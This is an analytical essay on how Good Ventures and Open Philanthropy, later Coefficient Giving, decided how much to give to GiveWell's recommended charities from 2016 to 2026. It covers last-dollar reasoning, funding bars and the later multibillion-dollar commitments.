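This depends heavily on how much good saved money does, as some rough arithmetic shows. To cover all of Y, Good Ventures would have spent another $44.4 million. About $15 million of that would have replaced gifts from individuals, and about $29.4 million would have paid for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Suppose a dollar that Good Ventures saves does 90 percent as much good as one given to the top charities. Full funding then does more good only if the displaced donors give to something at least 70 percent as good as the top charities. If a saved dollar does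 only 60 percent as much good, full funding does more good even if the displaced donors stop giving entirely. If a saved dollar does more good than one given to the top charities, full funding does less good unless the displaced donors also find something better than the top charities.

This leaves out any future growth in individual giving, which GiveWell cared about. It also leaves out a benefit raised in a later EA Forum discussion, *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*. A participant called Wei suggested that if large donors covered more of the top charities' needs, small donors would have more reason to look for promising new projects. Neither Hoffman nor Karnofsky offered data on what displaced donors would do.

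### The last dollar

By the end of 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project had changed its mind about the value of money saved for later. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) compared grants made today with the "last dollar", the final money Good Ventures would spend as it used up its capital. A grant today has to do more good than that dollar would. In 2015 he had assumed that the last dollar might go to cash transfers, because he could not see where else billions of dollars would go. He now guessed, very tentatively, that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities.

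He gave four ways in which this could turn out to be true:

- He might decide that helping future generations matters most, which would favor scientific research, better policy and work to prevent global catastrophes.
- He might come to give much more weight to the suffering of animals, especially on factory farms.
- An outstanding cause might become able to use billions of dollars. His examples were risks from advanced AI and preparation for pandemics.
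- Something that nobody had thought of might turn out to be better.

He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that someone would develop transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He had seen few opportunities so far to fund work on the risks, but the Open Philanthropy Project was trying to build up the field.

To show how these possibilities add up, he supposed that each had an independent 10 percent chance of providing a use for the last dollar five times as good as the top charities. The chance that none of them works out is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

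1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

Even if the last dollar did no good in the other 66 percent of cases, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7 times that of a dollar given to the top charities.

The result depends heavily on the four possibilities being independent. Concern for future generations is also a major reason to work on AI risk, so these two may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all four succeed or fail together, the chance of finding a better use is only 10 percent. Suppose the last dollar otherwise goes to cash transfers, at about a fifth of the value of the top charities. It is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.7 times as much as a dollar given to the top charities, and the conclusion reverses. Karnofsky presented the calculation as a very rough way of thinking, and it cannot support much more than that, but it does show that a funder with decades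 to spend its money should take unlikely but much better opportunities seriously.

He attributed most of the change to further reflection, and credited Shulman and his colleague Nick Beckstead with especially helpful input. The project's growth also contributed. Karnofsky expected it to complete investigations of more than $100 million in grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million the year before, which made it easier to imagine spending billions well.

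### Why $50 million

Taken alone, the new view implied that Good Ventures should give the top charities as little as possible, but Karnofsky recommended $50 million. The Open Philanthropy Project tried to give substantial money in line with each moral outlook it found plausible, a policy it called worldview diversification. He thought most of the arguments for this applied only to the first $10 million to $20 million.

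The rest came from what he called conservatism. His opinion of the last dollar had changed once and might change again. If Good Ventures followed every change, its gifts to the top charities could swing by more than $100 million a year, and neither the charities nor other donors could plan. He also worried that he might be badly wrong about unusual causes in a way he could not express as a probability. He would not have felt he was acting ethically if he gave little or nothing to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save money for speculative projects such as AI research, though he admitted he was not sure this intuition was reasonable.

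Berger and Hassenfeld arrived at the same figure for similar reasons. Karnofsky described the figure as similar to what Good Ventures had given at the end of 2015. That comparison leaves out a $25 million grant to GiveDirectly in June 2015, mentioned in GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Paul Niehaus, Carolina Toth, and Ian Bassin* (2016). With that grant included, the top charities' total fell from about $70 million to $50 million.

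Hoffman did not accept this compromise. He thought that if the last dollar was better, Good Ventures should announce that it would phase out its gifts to the top charities. Otherwise the public would assume from its support that it considered those charities as good as its other options. He even proposed that GiveWell, the Open Philanthropy Project and Good Ventures offer refunds to donors who felt misled. Karnofsky replied that most of GiveWell's donors did not base their giving on Open Philanthropy's opinions, and that many had never heard of it. Both men had a point. A gradual change is sensible when a view is this unstable, but a donor who saw only the $50 million could easily have missed that Good Ventures' adviser now expected to find something better.

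Karnofsky also admitted a mistake. He had set aside a modest amount of time in 2016 to think about Good Ventures' gifts to the top charities, and had spent nearly all of it on coordination with other donors, because critics had given that subject a lot of attention and he worried that he was missing something basic. He now thought the last dollar was the more important question.

The new approach left more work unfunded. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) added Malaria Consortium, Sightsavers and the END Fund to the list. GiveWell expected about $27 million from other donors by the following June. GiveWell (2017) estimated that more than $100 million of very strong opportunities had gone unfunded in 2016, not counting GiveDirectly.

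Good Ventures now based its gifts to the top charities on its total giving and its other priorities, rather than on the size of the charities' funding gaps. This also answered much of Shulman's objection. An individual's gift to the Against Malaria Foundation could still lead Good Ventures to send more of its money to a different top charity the next year, but no formula would now reduce its total for the top charities.

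## From yearly budgets to multibillion-dollar commitments, 2017–2026

Karnofsky had chosen $50 million for 2016 largely by judgment. The next year Open Philanthropy adopted a rule that 10 percent of its available capital would go, over the long run, to "straightforward charity", a category it expected to match GiveWell's recommendations fairly well. Half of this was a fixed 5 percent of each year's giving, and the other half was a reserve it could spend quickly or slowly. The rule lasted only a few years, and the yearly amounts have since varied widely.

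| Announced | Amount | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $75.1 million | The new 10 percent rule |
| December 2018 | $64 million | Same rule |
| December 2019 | $54.6 million | Same rule |
| December 2020 | $100 million | A new spending model; the founders' wish to spend faster |
| November 2021 | $300 million, with $500 million a year planned for 2022 and 2023 | Larger assets; more good grants to fund |
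| July 2022 | $350 million | Falling stock market, partly offset by GiveWell's progress |
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years | Smaller assets; stronger competition from other causes |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | Recovering assets; a new comparison with GiveWell |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, replacing the $175 million | Expected money from future donors |
| November 2026 | $3.5 billion more for 2027 and 2028 | The founders' wish to spend faster; expected future donors |

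The table's 2017 figure is GiveWell's count of Good Ventures grants to the charities GiveWell recommended, part of $117.5 million from all donors. Good Ventures gave another $15.8 million in "incubation grants", which help develop future top charities. The two amounts together match the roughly $90 million reported in Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. The later figures are amounts set aside for GiveWell's recommendations, and charities did not always receive the money in the same year.

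### From a fixed share to a spending model

Karnofsky (2018) reported in *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that GiveWell aimed to use up the flexible reserve within 15 years. The same method gave a smaller total a year later. Karnofsky (2019) reported in *2019 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that more than 60 percent of that total went to Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive drugs during the malaria season.

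In 2020 Open Philanthropy kept the 10 percent assumption but built a computer model, with GiveWell's help, to decide how fast to spend the money. The model simulated many futures, varying how quickly grants get worse as a funder spends more in one year, how fast good opportunities disappear as the world improves, how much other donors give, and what investments earn. Many levels of spending came out almost equally good. In *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Karnofsky (2020) wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz preferred to spend faster, all else equal, so he recommended $100 million, a round number at the top of the range.

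Open Philanthropy tripled that sum in 2021. Its assets had grown, GiveWell was finding many more good grants, and Open Philanthropy had decided to value saving lives more highly relative to raising incomes. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) also gave easier planning as a reason. Open Philanthropy had previously hoped to fund everything GiveWell found above a certain standard, which left GiveWell unsure how much money it would have. An amount announced years ahead would let GiveWell hire researchers and develop larger grants. GiveWell hoped to find $1 billion of highly cost-effective grants a year by 2025, and it planned to carry about $110 million from 2021 into 2022 because it expected better opportunities soon.

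### Why GiveWell's share moves so much

The stock market fell in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's available assets shrank by about 40 percent in half a year, so it set aside $350 million for GiveWell's recommended charities instead of the planned $500 million. In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) explained the cut with an imaginary list of every grant Open Philanthropy could make over the next 50 years, ranked by the good each would do per dollar. Open Philanthropy would fund the list from the top until its money ran out, and the last grant it funded would set the funding bar. With less money, it would stop higher up the list, so the bar would rise.

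A higher bar affects GiveWell's grants more than most. In Berger and Favaloro's example, a bed net charity's first $10 million is worth 1,100x and its second is still worth 1,000x, because the charity can expand into an area with only slightly less malaria. A charity that looks for new malaria treatments may not find enough scientists to hire, so the value might fall from 2,000x for its first $10 million to 500x for its second. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the bed net charity loses half its money, while the research charity loses nothing because its second $10 million was already well below the bar.

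GiveWell softened the cut by finding at least $600 million of grants that it rated 8 or more times as good as cash transfers, compared with the $430 million Open Philanthropy had expected. The model suggested giving between $250 million and $450 million. Open Philanthropy announced a figure near the middle before it knew what other donors would give, so that their gifts would not reduce its own.

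By October 2023 the bar had risen from between about 1,100x and 1,200x to slightly over 2,000x. Open Philanthropy had a third less money than at the end of 2021. It also planned to spend more on global catastrophic risks than it had expected, and some of its newer programs, such as air quality in South Asia, had produced strong grants that competed with GiveWell's. It had already promised the staff running its own global health and wellbeing programs about 75 percent of those programs' projected 2024 spending, so the amount for GiveWell was easier to change.

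The new commitment of $300 million over three years returned annual support to its 2020 level. Open Philanthropy guessed that GiveWell's weakest grants might be up to 30 percent less cost-effective than its own. It wrote that this could be its last large commitment to GiveWell's recommendations if the difference proved real and lasting. GiveWell (2023) no longer expected to raise $1 billion in 2025 and said it had no well-developed view of how the two organizations' grants compared. GiveWell (2025) wrote that it had not expected the support to continue past 2025.

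### Comparing the two bars

The support continued because Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, changed its estimate of that difference. Coefficient Giving's rule is to fund GiveWell's recommendations until the weakest grant GiveWell still makes is about as good as the weakest grant Coefficient Giving itself still makes in global health and wellbeing. If GiveWell's is better, Coefficient Giving can do more good with the same budget by moving money from its own weakest grants to GiveWell's.

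To apply the rule, Coefficient Giving has to convert between two units. GiveWell measures in multiples of its benchmark, which in 2023 was still cash transfers to very poor people. Coefficient Giving defines 1x as the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it values a year of healthy life at $100,000. To reach 2,000x, a grant has to either save a year of healthy life for every $50 or raise four people's incomes by 1 percent for a year for every $1. A 1 percent raise counts the same at any income, and for someone earning $50,000 it is worth $500, so four such raises are worth $2,000.

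Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) changed two parts of the conversion. One was an adjustment for how strictly each organization judges evidence, which rose from 1.18 to 1.6. The other was the share of GiveWell's benefits that come from better health, which rose from 50 to 77 percent. This matters because Coefficient Giving gives health 25 percent more weight relative to income than GiveWell does:

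Old health adjustment: 0.50 × 1.25 + 0.50 = 1.125

New health adjustment: 0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23 = 1.1925

Combined change: (1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1.1925 ÷ 1.125) ≈ 1.44

GiveWell's grants therefore looked 44 percent more cost-effective than before, and 9x in GiveWell's units now equaled roughly 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving expected both organizations' marginal grants in 2026 to be at about that level.

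The increase from 1.18 to 1.6 accounts for most of the change. It came from an exercise in which each organization estimated the value of some of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving rated GiveWell's grants only 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did, but it rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in 2022. Many of Coefficient Giving's grants pay for research or policy work that has a small chance of a large success.

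Coefficient Giving gave the two sets of researchers equal weight. It probably arrived at both factors by taking the harmonic mean, an average that leans toward the smaller number. The harmonic mean of 1.11 and 3 is about 1.6, and that of 1.11 and 1.27 is about 1.18. GiveWell's grants gained in the comparison mainly because GiveWell's staff doubted Coefficient Giving's grants.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its bar to about 1,000x, or 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell had cut its own bar from 8x to 6x earlier that year:

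6 × (2,000 ÷ 9) ≈ 1,333x

GiveWell's marginal grant therefore seemed to do about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's, and the rule implied that GiveWell should get more money. Coefficient Giving thought GiveWell might lower its bar again as the new money arrived. If it did not, Coefficient Giving would consider raising its own bar or moving more money to GiveWell.

This conclusion depends on whose judgment of Coefficient Giving's grants one trusts. Relying only on Coefficient Giving's researchers gives a factor of 1.11, which converts GiveWell's 6x to about 925x, slightly below the 1,000x bar. Relying only on GiveWell's researchers gives a factor of 3, which converts it to 2,500x.

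Neither organization treats the numbers as precise. Coefficient Giving wrote in December 2025 that the margin of error was substantial and that nobody should take the estimates literally. GiveWell gives such comparisons even less weight, because estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". In an earlier document, GiveWell called the choice of its own bar a "somewhat subjective judgment call". Coefficient Giving gave a little more than its calculation suggested because it suspected it was mildly biased toward its own work. The comparison is good enough to show that a large commitment to GiveWell is reasonable, but not to show whether $175 million is better than $300 million.

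### One billion dollars for 2026

Seven months after the $175 million commitment, Coefficient Giving raised it to $1 billion. GiveWell had directed $427 million from all its donors in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026). According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), the most important reason for the increase was that Coefficient Giving now expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from both Good Ventures and other donors.

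If other donors will spend more later, that is a reason to spend more now. Each year donors can fund the best opportunities first, and what is left does less good. If donors will have far more money in 2029 than in 2026, an extra dollar saves more lives in 2026. Charities also need time to hire staff, enter new regions and make larger plans, so money spent now should help them use later gifts well.

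Much of the expected money depends on what Coefficient Giving called "some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) adds that nobody knows how much of this wealth its owners will soon give away, or what share will go to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. If the money never comes, Good Ventures will have made grants at 1,000x with money it could have saved for better grants.

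Coefficient Giving cited rapid progress in AI as a secondary reason for spending sooner. If people develop very powerful AI safely, the world could become so much richer that poor countries need less help. Berger and his colleague Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, disagreed about how soon this might happen. The third reason was the founders' long-standing preference for faster spending.

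GiveWell had been preparing to handle larger sums. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, and that it had committed over $400 million in the first half of 2026. In August it recommended the largest grant in its history, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for about 90 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million of the grant, only part of which came from the $1 billion commitment (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for their next net campaigns.

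### The commitment of November 2026

In July Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", and repeated the phrase "one-off surge" in September. On November 30 it committed another $3.5 billion. GiveWell's core grantmaking will get $1.5 billion of this in 2027, 50% more than in 2026. The other $2 billion is for malaria, across 2027 and 2028. Including the $1 billion for 2026, the commitments total $4.5 billion over three years.

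The explanation had also changed. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) called the reasoning largely the same as in July, but wrote that the main reason for the increase was Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster, which had been third on July's list. He justified that wish by citing the donors expected in the future and the time needed to build capacity, and did not cite AI as a reason.

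Money was going out more slowly than the commitments were growing. By November 30, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, worth about $373.4 million. Even if all of that came from the year's $1 billion, more than $600 million remained with a month to go. This doesn't necessarily mean GiveWell had run out of good grants, since it had deliberately spread Open Philanthropy's money over several years in the past. But in December 2025, when the commitment was only $175 million, Coefficient Giving had warned that GiveWell would probably be unable to spend it all in 2026.

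GiveWell will also make the malaria grants itself. Until now it has recommended grants, and Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have made them, but they will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell. Open Philanthropy had already decided in 2021 to defer more to GiveWell on individual grants and save its closer review for once a year. The new arrangement gives GiveWell more control over where the money goes and more responsibility if a grant fails. Outside scrutiny of those grants is more important because the two organizations' boards overlap.

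Some of the money will go through the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a partnership between GiveWell and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the largest international funder of malaria programs. The accelerator will concentrate on countries with heavy malaria burdens, covering fewer countries than the Global Fund's usual grants, and will pay only for programs that meet GiveWell's bar. Global Fund (2026) announced a first installment of nearly $55 million, which its board was expected to approve in mid-December. Gavi (2026), an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, also announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for its malaria vaccine program.

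### Doubts about giving so much through GiveWell

Other donors have reason to ask whether GiveWell still needs them. As it raises more money, it has to fund less cost-effective grants, and a grant at 6x does a quarter less good per dollar than one at 8x. Coefficient Giving conceded in July that it was partly rational for donors to look elsewhere, but thought they could easily overreact. GiveWell reported that most of its grants were still well above the bar, and that the lower bar might add only about $90 million of grants in 2026. Reid expected GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it could fund.

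The charities say they can use more money. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years. The charity has an interest in a high estimate, but the large grant it received in August had not met its needs. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argued that this grant changed when the charity would use a new donor's money but did not make the charity "full".

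Berger wrote in 2022 that some donors had held off on giving because of news of the planned $500 million and GiveWell's plan to carry money forward. He felt partly responsible for the funding gap that followed.

The equal-bars rule also brings back a version of funging. Coefficient Giving raised its support in December 2025 partly because GiveWell had received only $307 million from other donors in 2024, rather than the $421 million it had projected. If other donors give more, GiveWell's marginal grant becomes less cost-effective, and under the rule Coefficient Giving should send some of its money elsewhere.

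Relying so heavily on one evaluator is also risky. If GiveWell overestimates how many deaths bed nets prevent, or gives too little weight to benefits that are hard to measure, the mistake now affects billions of dollars. The 2025 exercise is somewhat reassuring, because Coefficient Giving's researchers came to nearly the same overall value for GiveWell's grants. This was partly because GiveWell's greater skepticism of evidence offset its inclusion of indirect benefits that Coefficient Giving leaves out.

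In September Coefficient Giving said it wanted global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself. It offered from $200,000 to more than $50 million each to new or growing funds run by independent managers. This could bring in more judgment from outside GiveWell, although the sums are small compared with $4.5 billion.

Some donors would rather see the money go to AI safety or another cause. The equal-bars rule doesn't resolve that disagreement, because it compares GiveWell with Coefficient Giving's other work in global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving decides separately how to divide money between that work and global catastrophic risks. Through 2022 the split was about 70 to 30 in favor of global health and wellbeing, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Open Philanthropy then reconsidered the split because the work on catastrophic risks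 could use more money than before.

Coefficient Giving replied in July that it was also rapidly expanding its work on AI. Its argument that AI favors faster spending is based on a fixed total for global health and wellbeing, so it supports spending that money sooner but doesn't address how large the total should be. Someone who still believes, as Karnofsky tentatively did in 2016, that the last dollar will do more good than GiveWell's top charities could agree with Coefficient Giving about timing and still want a smaller total.
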